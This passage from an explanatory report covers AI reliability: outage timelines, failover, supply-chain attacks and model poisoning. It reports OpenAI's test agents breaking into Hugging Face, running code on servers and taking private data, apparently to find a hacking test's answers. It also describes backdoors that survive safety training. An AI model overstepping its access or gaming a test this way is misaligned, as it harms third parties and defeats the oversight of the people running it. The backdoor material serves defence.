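5. Fix the problem and replay the same faults, as *AgentCheck* (2026) lets developers do with their own agents.

The comparison is fair only if every version gets the same tasks, faults and success criteria. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) follows this rule. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) fixes the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, so its faults are exactly repeatable. It also sets explicit budgets so an agent can't pass by retrying forever.

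The sample-size formula used earlier for canary sets gives about 80 faulty runs of each version to show that a fix raised self-recovery from 60% to 80%. Detecting rare disasters takes more runs. If an agent does nothing destructive in 60 runs, the true rate of destructive runs could still be as high as 5%, and 300 clean runs lower that limit to 1%.

The organisation should therefore also assume that the agent will eventually do as much damage as its permissions allow. In the test account, an engineer can use the agent's credentials to try to delete everything, including the backups. A second engineer, who hasn't seen the first one's commands, then restores the service from the written instructions while a colleague times the recovery.

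## ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on 3 September 2026: backups that failed together

On Thursday 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages within the same few hours. Grok is the chatbot of SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which many reports still call xAI. A business that used one of the three and kept another as its fallback could have lost both.

### The timeline

Times are in UTC, seven hours ahead of California.

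| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Cause given by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 or 13:26 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | about 17:07 | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | about 14:43 | 15:17 (first fix), 16:55 (closed) | A routing error |
| Gemini | about 14:45 | about 15:15 | None; Google didn't confirm an outage |

The times come mostly from the companies' status pages, and reports differ by a few minutes. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* puts the start of Claude's errors at 13:23, while Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives 13:26 and lists an earlier 19-minute fault in one model, Claude Sonnet 5. Grok had the longest outage, at three hours and 37 minutes, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. OpenAI fixed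 its routing error after 34 minutes, but ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex then had more errors, as Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports. All three services had problems at the same time for 34 minutes, or for up to 93 minutes counting until Claude recovered.

Downdetector, a site where users report outages, received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT worldwide, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. In the US, reports peaked at over 35,000 for ChatGPT, compared with about 1,400 for Claude and 1,200 for Grok. Grok was down longest but drew the fewest reports, so these counts mostly reflect how many people use each service.

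The evidence of an outage at Google's Gemini is weaker. Users complained, and outside monitors recorded failed requests for about half an hour. Google's AI Studio reported a problem with newly created API keys, the credentials a program needs to call a model. This could have affected anyone who waited until that morning to sign up for Gemini as a backup.

### What is known about the causes

SpaceXAI gave the most specific explanation, an outage at its "Memphis compute center". It apologised to Grok's users and to its "impacted compute partners", companies that rent computing power from it, but didn't name the partners or disclose what had gone wrong, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

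ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that Anthropic, a compute partner of the company behind Grok, signed a deal in May to rent "all of the compute capacity" at Colossus 1, one of that company's Memphis data centres. Anthropic may have been one of the *impacted* partners, but this is an inference. Claude's errors began within minutes of Grok's, and Anthropic described its own problem as one of infrastructure. However, Anthropic also uses computing capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Claude's recorded start is also slightly earlier than Grok's, but this is weak evidence against a shared cause because a company logs a fault when its monitoring detects it. A shared failure in Memphis is the most likely explanation for these two outages, but neither company had confirmed it in the coverage that followed.

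Anthropic sometimes blames a supplier in public. On 28 August it cited "an issue with an upstream cloud provider" for trouble with two of its products. In November, Anthropic (2026) named Microsoft when a Microsoft 365 fault broke Claude's email and calendar tools for just over a day. Its silence about Memphis might mean that the September fault was its own, or that it did not want to embarrass the company it rents from there.

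Nothing published ties OpenAI's routing error to Memphis. Many reports pointed to a failure in a Microsoft Azure region in the eastern US, but Notebookcheck found no entry for that region on that day in Azure's official history. Amazon and Google reported no cloud downtime either, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, told ITPro its services were working normally. Some people on X suggested users switching from Claude and Grok had overwhelmed ChatGPT. The timing fits, since ChatGPT failed more than an hour after the other two, but OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention extra load. OpenAI has since marked the incident "Write-up published", so its customers can check the write-up for details the press didn't have in September.

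A rough calculation shows how much coincidence is plausible. Suppose each service has $n$ outages of length $d$ at random moments in a period $T$. The expected number of overlaps in that period is

$$\text{two services: } n^2\,\frac{2d}{T} \qquad\qquad \text{three services: } 3n^3\left(\frac{d}{T}\right)^2$$

If each service has five independent two-hour outages every 90 days, outages at two particular services will overlap about once in five years, and outages at all three about once in 780 years. Outages probably cluster in working hours, when traffic is heavy and engineers make changes. If they all fell in the busiest third of the week, the intervals would shrink to about two years and 86 years. Three unrelated failures are therefore hard to believe. If one failure in Memphis hit both Grok and Claude, the only coincidence is that it overlapped with OpenAI's routing error, and an overlap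 of that kind happens every few years.

Cursor, the company whose coding agent deleted PocketOS's data, offers models from several providers. It still had a disruption that morning, which it blamed on problems at Grok and Claude. If both problems originated in Memphis, two of Cursor's suppliers depended on the same site. Having several models also helps a programmer halfway through a task on Claude only if Cursor or the programmer can move the task to another model. From 14:43, OpenAI's models might not have been a reliable alternative.

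### How often the services are down

Availability is the share of time that a service works. OpenAI and Anthropic publish it for a rolling 90-day window. The September figures below are from Notebookcheck, and the earlier ones are from OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic (2026).

| Service | Earlier in 2026 | 90 days to 4 September | Hours lost in those 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's APIs | 99.99% (December to March) | 99.94% | 1.3 |
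| ChatGPT | 99.91% (December to March) | 99.64% | 7.8 |
| Claude API | 99.17% (to 10 June) | 99.5% | 10.8 |
| Claude Code | 99.02% (to 10 June) | 99.44% | 12.1 |
| claude.ai | 98.82% (to 10 June) | 99.4% | 13.0 |

Claude became more available over the summer, while ChatGPT became less available. Claude's improvement was already visible in the 90 days to 26 August, for which Anthropic (2026) reported 99.36% availability for claude.ai.

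OpenAI's API, which lets programs call its models directly, had much less downtime than ChatGPT. One reason is that a chat product has more parts that can break. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 21 July a database failure stopped some people from signing in while the models kept answering. But the API and ChatGPT can also fail together. Four days later, according to OpenAI, a faulty configuration update broke authentication for ChatGPT, Codex and the API platform, so a company that kept the API as its backup for ChatGPT would have lost both.

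The suppliers calculate these figures themselves and average them over all customers and models. OpenAI notes that availability may differ for individual customers. A service that gives wrong answers still counts as available, so the figures don't cover faults like Claude's in August 2025.

Incident counts are a poor guide to availability. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) found at least one open incident at OpenAI during 58% of the hours in July, yet ChatGPT was available 99.64% of the time over a 90-day window that included most of that month. Most of those incidents must have affected few people or minor functions.

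Ookla, the company behind Downdetector, counts days on which a service draws more than ten times its median number of user reports. It found six such days across four AI apps in the US in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla* (2026). User growth may explain part of the rise. If the median covers the whole period, a fast-growing service will pass the threshold more easily towards the end, even if it fails no more often.

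### Why two providers are not twice as safe

A provider with 99.5% availability, the recent figure for the Claude API, is down for $0.005 \times 8{,}760 = 43.8$ hours a year. If a second provider has the same availability and fails independently, both are down together for $0.005^2 \times 8{,}760 = 0.22$ hours, or 13 minutes, a year.

That result depends almost entirely on the word "independently". Reliability engineers use a simple correction called the beta-factor model, in which a share $\beta$ of each component's failures has a common cause and takes down all the components at once. If each provider is down for a fraction $u$ of the time, both are down for approximately

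$$U = \beta u + \bigl[(1-\beta)\,u\bigr]^2$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the common failures contribute 4.4 hours a year and the independent ones about 11 minutes. The total, nearly 4.6 hours, is 21 times what it would be with no common failures.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two providers both down, per year | Three providers all down, per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 4 seconds |
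| 1% | 39 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 10% | 4.6 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 50% | 22 hours | 22 hours |

If 10% of failures are common to all providers, adding a third provider cuts downtime by about 11 minutes a year. Halving that share would cut it by over two hours, so a buyer in this position gains more from choosing two providers with less in common than from adding a third.

If ChatGPT and claude.ai failed independently, their recent published rates of downtime imply that both would be down at once for roughly three minutes every 90 days. On the morning of 3 September, their outages overlapped for at least 34 minutes, about as much as chance would produce in three years. One event is not enough to estimate $\beta$, but it suggests that zero is probably too low.

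Other outages have a documented common cause. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) describes one from June 2025, when Google Cloud copied a policy update with blank fields to its systems around the world within seconds. The blank fields triggered a software defect, and many Google services returned errors for about three hours. Several Cloudflare services, including one that runs AI models, also failed because they used a storage product that relied on storage affected by the Google outage. A customer who had bought from both companies for redundancy would have had a shared dependency without knowing it.

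In November 2025, Cloudflare sent an oversized file to its whole network, and the software that read it failed everywhere. The network had plenty of redundancy but no diversity. A language model paired with a list of rules is diverse, and so are two models from different developers on different clouds, at least for outages.

A buyer can't easily find out how diverse two AI suppliers are. Anthropic rents from a company that sells a rival chatbot, which comparing the two products would not have revealed. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that companies can't assess how concentrated their dependencies are, or how likely a repeat is, without clear causes. Tauschek recommends recording the model supplier, cloud, region, network services, login provider and data stores behind each important use, and not counting two models as independent until that list is complete.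 Much of this information has to come from suppliers, so it is better to ask for it before signing the contract. The answers can still go out of date, since Anthropic's Memphis deal was less than four months old on 3 September.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Two services can also stay up and make the same mistake. Some organisations ask several models the same question and take the majority answer, or have one model check another's answers. Both methods depend on the models making different mistakes.

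Software engineers once had the same hope for conventional programs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence decision. They ran every program on a million test inputs. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, far more than if the failures had been independent. The students had worked separately but tended to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

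Language models have more in common than those students did, because developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one of the leaderboards, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar errors. So did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different developers, so a buyer who chooses the two best models available is more likely to get two that make the same mistakes.

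Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when two or three of them err:

$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.028$$

So the vote cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Now suppose that half of each model's errors come from questions that defeat all three. These make up 5% of questions. To reach 10% overall, each model must err independently on 5.26% of the remaining questions, and the majority is wrong with probability

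$$0.05 + 0.95\,\bigl[3(0.0526)^2(0.9474) + (0.0526)^3\bigr] = 0.058$$

The vote still helps, but its 5.8% error rate is twice what independent models would give. Adding more models hardly lowers it. A majority vote of five models with the same shared errors would still be wrong on 5.1% of questions, compared with 0.9% for five independent models.

Shared errors do the most damage where an organisation treats agreement between models as a sign that an answer is safe. All three models agree on a wrong answer once in 1,000 questions in the independent case, and 50 times in the shared case. An insurer that sends claims to a clerk only when the models disagree would pass all 50 wrong answers without a clerk checking them.

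The 60% that Kim and colleagues found measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer once both have failed. It can't replace the "half" in this example, which is the fraction of one model's failures that the others share. A buyer can estimate that fraction from its canary set. Two models that each get 50 of 500 questions wrong would both miss about five of the same questions if their errors were independent, and about 26 if half of their errors were shared. That difference is large enough to see without a statistical test. If the number of shared errors is high, a clerk or a fixed rule, such as one that holds back any payment above a certain sum, will add more protection than another model.

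### How failover works

Failover is an automatic switch to a fallback when the main component fails. For language models, a program called a gateway usually makes the switch. It receives all of a company's requests and sends each one to a provider.

The gateway first has to detect the failure. It can do this with health checks, which are small test requests sent regularly, ideally to the same model and region the company uses for real work. Relying on the supplier's status page is slower. On 3 September, OpenAI's routing error began at about 14:43, but its first notice appeared at 14:58, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). OpenAI had fixed the error by 15:17, so a gateway that relied on the notice would have detected the error only after almost half of its duration had passed.

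Real requests need a timeout, the longest the gateway will wait before giving up. Choosing one is difficult because a language model can take minutes to respond even when it is working normally. A common compromise is to set one limit for the first piece of the answer and a longer one for the whole answer.

If the main provider is completely down, though, waiting for every request to time out wastes a lot of time. A circuit breaker prevents this. It has three states:

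- When it is closed, requests go to the main provider and the breaker counts failures.
- When failures pass a set level it opens, and every request goes straight to the fallback.
- After a pause it becomes half-open and lets a few requests through as a test. If they succeed it closes, and if they fail it opens again.

Suppose a company sends 100 requests a minute with a 30-second timeout, and its provider stops answering for 170 minutes, as long as Claude's main incident on 3 September. Without a circuit breaker, 17,000 requests each wait 30 seconds, a total of 142 hours. A breaker that opens after 20 timeouts lets about 70 requests through first, because the company keeps sending requests while the earliest ones wait to time out. If the breaker then tests the provider once a minute, about 240 requests wait in all, a total of two hours.

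Many outages are partial, and "elevated errors" might mean that one request in five fails. A breaker that opens after five failures in a row would then take about 3,900 requests on average to open, or 39 minutes in this example. One that opens when ten of the last 50 requests have failed will usually open within a minute or two, and at a normal error rate of 1% it will almost never open by mistake.

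Incorrect error codes can also make the gateway respond in the wrong way. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 2 June its systems incorrectly rejected Codex requests with code 429, which normally means that a customer has sent too many requests. A gateway that acted on the code would have slowed down and waited when it should have switched.

Suppliers use circuit breakers too. The Next Web (2026) reported that during the authentication failure of 25 July, users of OpenAI's services received an error whose internal label ended in "circuit_open". The error probably came from a breaker cutting off a failing part of OpenAI's own system.

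Retries need a strict limit, because they add traffic to a service that is already struggling. If a program makes up to four attempts at each request, a complete outage quadruples the traffic it sends. The attempts multiply when several layers retry. If an agent, a software library and a gateway each make up to four attempts, one request can become $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ requests. It is safer to let only one layer retry and to cap retries at, say, 10% of ordinary traffic. Longer, slightly random waits between attempts stop thousands of clients from returning at the same instant.

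Switching back to a vendor that has just recovered is also risky. On 23 July, a network fault at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers disrupted OpenAI's services from 07:44 Pacific time. They recovered at 11:16, but the provider's automatic protection against attacks then caused a second disruption, which lasted until 14:26 (OpenAI, 2026). A gateway that moved all its traffic back at 11:16 would have failed twice that day. Returning 5% of the traffic first, and the rest over an hour, would have exposed far fewer requests to the second disruption.

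Switching a long-running agent to another model is harder than switching a single question. Tauschek points out that a failed request may involve minutes of work, several tool calls and half-finished changes. If another model takes over without a record of what the first one did, it may repeat some of the work, so failover for agents needs the same ledgers and idempotency keys as crash recovery.

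### Whether a second provider is worth having

If each provider is available 99.5% of the time and a tenth of outages affect both, adding a second provider reduces the time without any model from 44 hours a year to 4.6. If keeping the second provider ready costs £60,000 a year, it is worth paying for when an hour without a model costs more than about £1,500. A call centre could easily lose that much, but an office that uses a chatbot to tidy up its emails doesn't, because that work can wait.

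Most of the work in maintaining a backup model is testing. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, warns that automatic failover between models adds complexity and that companies need a set of evaluations for every model they might use. Instructions that work well on one model may work badly on another, which may format its output differently, call tools in another way or refuse requests that the first accepts. The company has to rerun the tests whenever either supplier updates its model. It also has to keep the second account, its credentials and its usage limits active, or the switch will fail when it is needed.

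An untuned backup can do more harm than having no backup. Suppose the insurer's usual model is 95% correct and its backup, running on instructions written for the usual model, is only 85% correct. As before, let a missing answer do 1 unit of harm and an unnoticed wrong answer $k$ units. During an outage, the backup does an average of $0.15k$ units of harm per request, compared with 1 for no answer, so it is worth switching on only if $k$ is below about 6.7. $k$ may well be that low for sorting routine claims, but it probably isn't for approving large payments, so those claims should wait in a queue.

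Thoughtworks suggests using the same model from another host. The existing instructions then mostly carry over. Anthropic's status page lists Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms separately from its own API. A second host would protect against a failure in one company's data centres or login system, but not against errors in the model itself. It may also depend on something that the first host uses.

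The strongest reason to doubt a popular backup is that everyone else may plan to use it too. Suppose one provider handles 100,000 requests a minute and a smaller rival handles 20,000, with room for 30% more. If the first fails and only a tenth of its traffic moves over, the rival's load rises by 50%, well past its limit. The Tom's Guide article *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* suggests that something similar happened to Claude earlier, when people left ChatGPT in protest at a defence contract. That migration took days, whereas automatic failover would move the traffic in seconds. Reserved capacity can help if the supplier guarantees it by contract, but it costs money all year.

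Gemini had no confirmed outage on 3 September, so companies that had already tested it as their second provider may have kept working. But nobody could have known beforehand to choose Gemini.

The gateway is a new single point of failure. If it is 99.9% available, it is down for 8.8 hours a year, nearly twice as long as the two providers together. Total downtime is about 13 hours, still much less than the 44 hours with one provider. If the gateway is only 99.5% available, the total is about 48 hours, and the company would be better off with one provider and no gateway. Tauschek therefore recommends a redundant gateway under the company's own control. It should be simple, and its monitoring should run somewhere else. During an outage of Amazon's storage service in 2017, Amazon couldn't use the console for its own status page, because the console depended on the same storage. An attacker who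 gets into a gateway can also steal the credentials for every provider behind it.

A fallback can be simpler than another large model in the cloud. Notebookcheck suggests a small model on the company's own hardware, such as Meta's free Muse Glimmer, which runs on 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. It is less capable, but it keeps working when the internet connection fails. Thoughtworks proposes going back to ordinary keyword search when an AI search tool is down. Such fallbacks share almost nothing with the main provider, so their $\beta$ is close to zero, and traffic from other companies can't overload them.

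A company can test any fallback by blocking the main provider at the gateway for an hour on a working day. Staff should record how long the switch took, how many answers were wrong, what the hour cost and whether switching back went smoothly. They should then block the main and backup providers together, because some companies would have lost both on 3 September.

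## Attacks on the components AI systems are built from: Hugging Face and LiteLLM in 2026

A gateway can keep a company working through an outage at one model provider, but it also holds the company's keys to all its providers. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free program that many companies use as a gateway. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets for other organisations to build on. Users of both had to work out whether they could still trust what they had downloaded or stored.

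### LiteLLM, March 2026

The malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, appeared on 24 March on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry for Python software. They contained code to steal cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). LiteLLM believes the compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner it used in its release process.

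Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. The figures below come from LiteLLM, from FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, which analysed the registry's download logs, and from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

| Account | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | about 40 minutes | not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | over 119,000 |

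The two download counts are fairly close per minute (about 1,000 and 800), so most of the gap between them comes from the length of the window. Neither is a count of victims, because one company's build servers can download the same package many times a day.

The disagreement matters to anyone searching old logs. LiteLLM warned everyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, which covers all three estimates. But the user-contributed search scripts on the same page stop at 12:44 by default. If PyPI's 2 hours 32 minutes started at 10:39, the packages were available until 13:11, and a company that ran the scripts unchanged could have missed the last 27 minutes.

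A machine may have upgraded since the attack, so checking which version is installed today doesn't show whether it ever had the compromised one. LiteLLM told users to check their computers, automated builds, container images (packaged copies of software ready to run) and deployment logs. Some users had LiteLLM without knowing it because another package had installed it. According to the company, the attack did not affect customers of its cloud service or users of its official container image.

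FutureSearch found that installing version 1.82.8 was enough to trigger its malicious code, whereas the code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the gateway component. LiteLLM still told users of either version to treat every credential on the machine as stolen and replace it. That is sensible advice, because few companies can prove afterwards that a program never loaded a particular component.

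Mercor was the first victim to come forward (Hartman, 2026, *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*). It supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and it confirmed the breach to Fortune (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Thieves reportedly took four terabytes, including source code and database records (Alger, 2026, *AI Startup Mercor, Which Works With Open AI and Anthropic*). The attack affected Meta through its supplier's supplier. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and a class action covering more than 40,000 people followed (The Next Web, 2026, *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk*).

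### Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI's agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, from 11 to 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026). They were apparently looking for the answers to a hacking test that OpenAI had set them. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

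Hugging Face's first announcement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported that an intruder had accessed some internal datasets and credentials used by the company's services. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (apps that users host on the site), but it didn't yet know whether the intruder had reached customer data. Eleven days later, it reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected with the hacking test, and records of searches on the dataset server, as quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

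OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, more than six weeks after the intrusion ended. The report revealed that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This is consistent with the figure of five datasets, which counts only customer content.

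Hugging Face recommended that users replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts, and promised to contact affected parties directly. Customers had little other information, because only Hugging Face had the logs that showed which private datasets the agents had opened. LiteLLM's users, by contrast, could tell from their own build logs whether they were affected.

### An inventory of models, data and software

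An AI bill of materials is a list of everything that goes into an AI system. Software companies already keep such lists for code, and the two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for models and datasets. For the insurer's claims sorter, the list might look like this:

| Component | What the insurer records |
|---|---|
| Language model | Exact revision, source, download date and a hash of each file |
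| Training examples added by the insurer | Origin, hash, who approved them and which model versions used them |
| Software packages | Version and hash, including packages that other packages bring in |
| Instructions and settings | Each version and the dates it was in use |
| Credentials | What each one opens, where it is stored and when it expires, but never the secret itself |
| Outside services | Supplier, model version, region and an emergency contact |

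An inventory saves time when a warning arrives. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) is a machine-readable advisory that names the two compromised LiteLLM versions, so a program can compare it with the inventory in seconds. A company with 200 systems and no inventory might spend half an hour checking each one, or 100 hours in total, while an attacker already has its keys.

That search only works if the inventory keeps its history and includes indirect components. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them would have accepted a malicious version. It didn't count packages that depend on LiteLLM indirectly.

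### Pinned versions, hashes and signatures

Installing software without specifying a version usually installs the newest one. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations on 24 March didn't specify a version. Pinning a version prevents new releases from being installed automatically. Users can also pin downloaded models, because Hugging Face keeps each model's earlier revisions and lets users request a particular one.

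A version number doesn't verify a file's contents, so a careful company also records a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from those contents. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash. A lock file stores the exact version and hash of every package a system needs, and the installer rejects any package that doesn't match. PyPI warns that `pip freeze`, a popular command for listing installed packages, records versions but not hashes.

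A hash can show only that a file hasn't changed since somebody recorded the hash, not that the file was safe to begin with. The attackers published the bad LiteLLM versions through a maintainer's account, so a hash taken from the registry that day would have matched the malicious file.

A digital signature adds evidence of who released a file, but it also fails if the thief has the signing key. An attestation is harder to fake because it ties a package to the source code and the automated process that produced it. It would have helped here, since neither bad version had a matching release in LiteLLM's public code repository. LiteLLM has since adopted Trusted Publishers, PyPI's system for this, and signs its container images.

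PyPI also recommends a waiting period, such as refusing to install any release less than three days old. PyPI removed the bad LiteLLM versions within three hours, and the bad versions of telnyx, another package attacked in the same campaign, within four. A three-day wait would have avoided both. A wait also delays urgent security fixes, so some update tools skip it for those.

Waiting before installing a new release only helps if someone else finds the problem first. Users sent PyPI 13 reports about LiteLLM, the first 79 minutes after the upload. FutureSearch attributes the discovery to a bug in the malware that overloaded the machines it ran on. A quieter attack might have gone undetected for more than three days.

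### Limiting what stolen credentials can do

Removing a malicious package doesn't cancel the keys it has stolen. If a company replaces a key every 90 days, a thief who copies it on a random day can use it for 45 days on average, assuming nobody notices. With tokens that expire after an hour, the average is 30 minutes. But short-lived tokens don't help much while the malware is running, because it can steal each new one.

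Limits on what a credential can do help even then. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 of the agents' attempts to use the company's stores of credentials and keys, according to Dubach. But the agents did get into one stored secret, which held 136 keys. Keeping that many keys together has the same drawback as PocketOS's overpowered token.

It is also worth setting a spending limit on keys to AI models, because without one the loss from a theft depends on how much the thief spends. Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* reports that in October thieves took OpenAI and Anthropic keys that developers had stored with OpenCode, a coding assistant, and that some of those developers were billed for the thieves' requests. Suppose a company's gateway holds keys to five providers, each with a limit of £200 a day. If the keys are stolen and the company takes three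 days to notice, it can lose at most £3,000 in usage charges.

Users also need to keep track of the keys they have stored with suppliers. Hugging Face had disclosed an earlier incident in which someone may have accessed secrets stored in users' Spaces, according to TechTarget. Hugging Face now replaces its administrators' tokens more often, but customers still have to replace their own.

### Rebuilding from clean copies

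After a theft of credentials, the company should cancel the old keys at once but give new ones only to machines it has rebuilt, or the malware may steal those too. The company also shouldn't restore a full backup of an infected machine, since a copy made on the evening of 24 March could reinstall LiteLLM 1.82.8. Instead, engineers should start with an empty machine, install components whose hashes match the inventory, and then restore the data.

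The company needs its own copies of those components, because the supplier may have withdrawn a version or may be offline while it investigates. Space is rarely a problem, since a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. Copying it over a one-gigabit connection takes about 19 minutes.

Replacing credentials can take much longer. If each of 136 keys needs ten minutes to replace and test, one person needs almost 23 hours. A team can find this out beforehand through a rehearsal, in which it rebuilds the system on an empty machine with PyPI and Hugging Face blocked, changes every credential and runs the canary set. Most teams will probably discover that some file they need exists only on the supplier's site.

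Hugging Face's recovery exposed a dependency on commercial AI models. Its staff wanted AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models they tried blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack code. Forlini identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. The analysis then took hours instead of days, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model tested and ready before an incident.

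### Why a poisoned model is harder to restore

If an attacker replaces a finished model file on a server, the company recovers much as it would from altered code. It sees that the file's hash no longer matches and restores a clean copy.

Poisoning is different because the attacker plants harmful examples in the data before or during training. What the model learns from them is spread across billions of weights, so there is no bad line for an engineer to find and delete. The finished file has a correct hash and a genuine signature, and every backup of it contains the same fault. A poisoned model can also contain a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input includes a particular trigger. Such a model can pass every question in a canary set because none of them contains the trigger.

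*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, examined whether an attacker must control a certain percentage of a model's training data to poison it. Researchers had often assumed so, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more data. To test this, the team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

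They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger phrase with meaningless text. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller model sizes and trained every combination three times, for 72 models in all. They measured success by comparing how garbled a model's output was with and without the trigger. Adding 100 documents didn't work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the 13-billion-parameter model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest one. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text.

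Inspecting a sample of the data would almost certainly miss the poisoned documents. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents if each has 1,000 tokens. Roughly one document in a million is poisoned, so a reviewer would have to read about three million randomly chosen documents to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one that is poisoned.

The study doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model do anything more complex or harmful than produce gibberish, such as write insecure code or ignore its safety training. It also doesn't show that the number stays the same for models far larger than 13 billion parameters. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, but a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's selection and filtering, which may be the hardest part. Smaller experiments found the same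 pattern in fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a finished model to a task, which many buyers do themselves.

Hugging Face hosts datasets that others use to train models, so an undetected change to one could spread into models elsewhere. Nothing published about the break-in suggests that the agents poisoned a model. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a guide to attacks on AI, covers poisoning of both predictive and generative systems and warns that some existing defences have limitations.

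### Retraining or removing the behaviour

The most dependable repair is to go back to a checkpoint from before the poisoned data entered, remove that data and train again. The cost depends on how far back the team has to go. A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

For the study's largest model, this gives $6 \times 13 \times 10^9 \times 260 \times 10^9 \approx 2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. A modern AI chip that performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second would need about 14,000 hours, which would cost around $42,000 at $3 an hour. If the poisoned batch of data came 60% of the way through training, the team would have to repeat only the last 40%, for about $17,000.

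Poison scattered through the whole dataset is much worse. If 250 poisoned documents are placed at random, the first appears, on average, after only 0.4% of training, so a team that wants a checkpoint with no exposure has to restart almost from the beginning. For the largest commercial models, that could cost many millions of dollars.

Retraining also fails if nobody knows which documents were bad, because the new model will learn from them again. The inventory therefore needs to record where each batch of data came from and when it entered training. A buyer that only fine-tuned a model can recover more easily. If its own examples were poisoned, it can use the original model as the clean checkpoint and repeat the fine-tuning, which may take a few hours.

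The cheaper approach is to train the poisoned model further until the behaviour disappears. In some of Souly and colleagues' experiments, more training on clean data weakened a backdoor. But Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, gave models a backdoor and then couldn't remove it with standard safety training. One model wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted weaknesses when told it was 2024. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. Training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so they behaved well in tests but kept the backdoor.

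The two results are compatible because the backdoors and training methods were different. Together they suggest that a team can't rely on removing a backdoor unless it knows the trigger and can test for it. Even then, a second trigger could remain. Removal might be acceptable for a model that tidies up emails, or as a stopgap during retraining. For a model that approves payments, a company should retrain or switch to another model, and keep fixed limits on what the model can approve in the meantime.

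### What a buyer can ask for and verify

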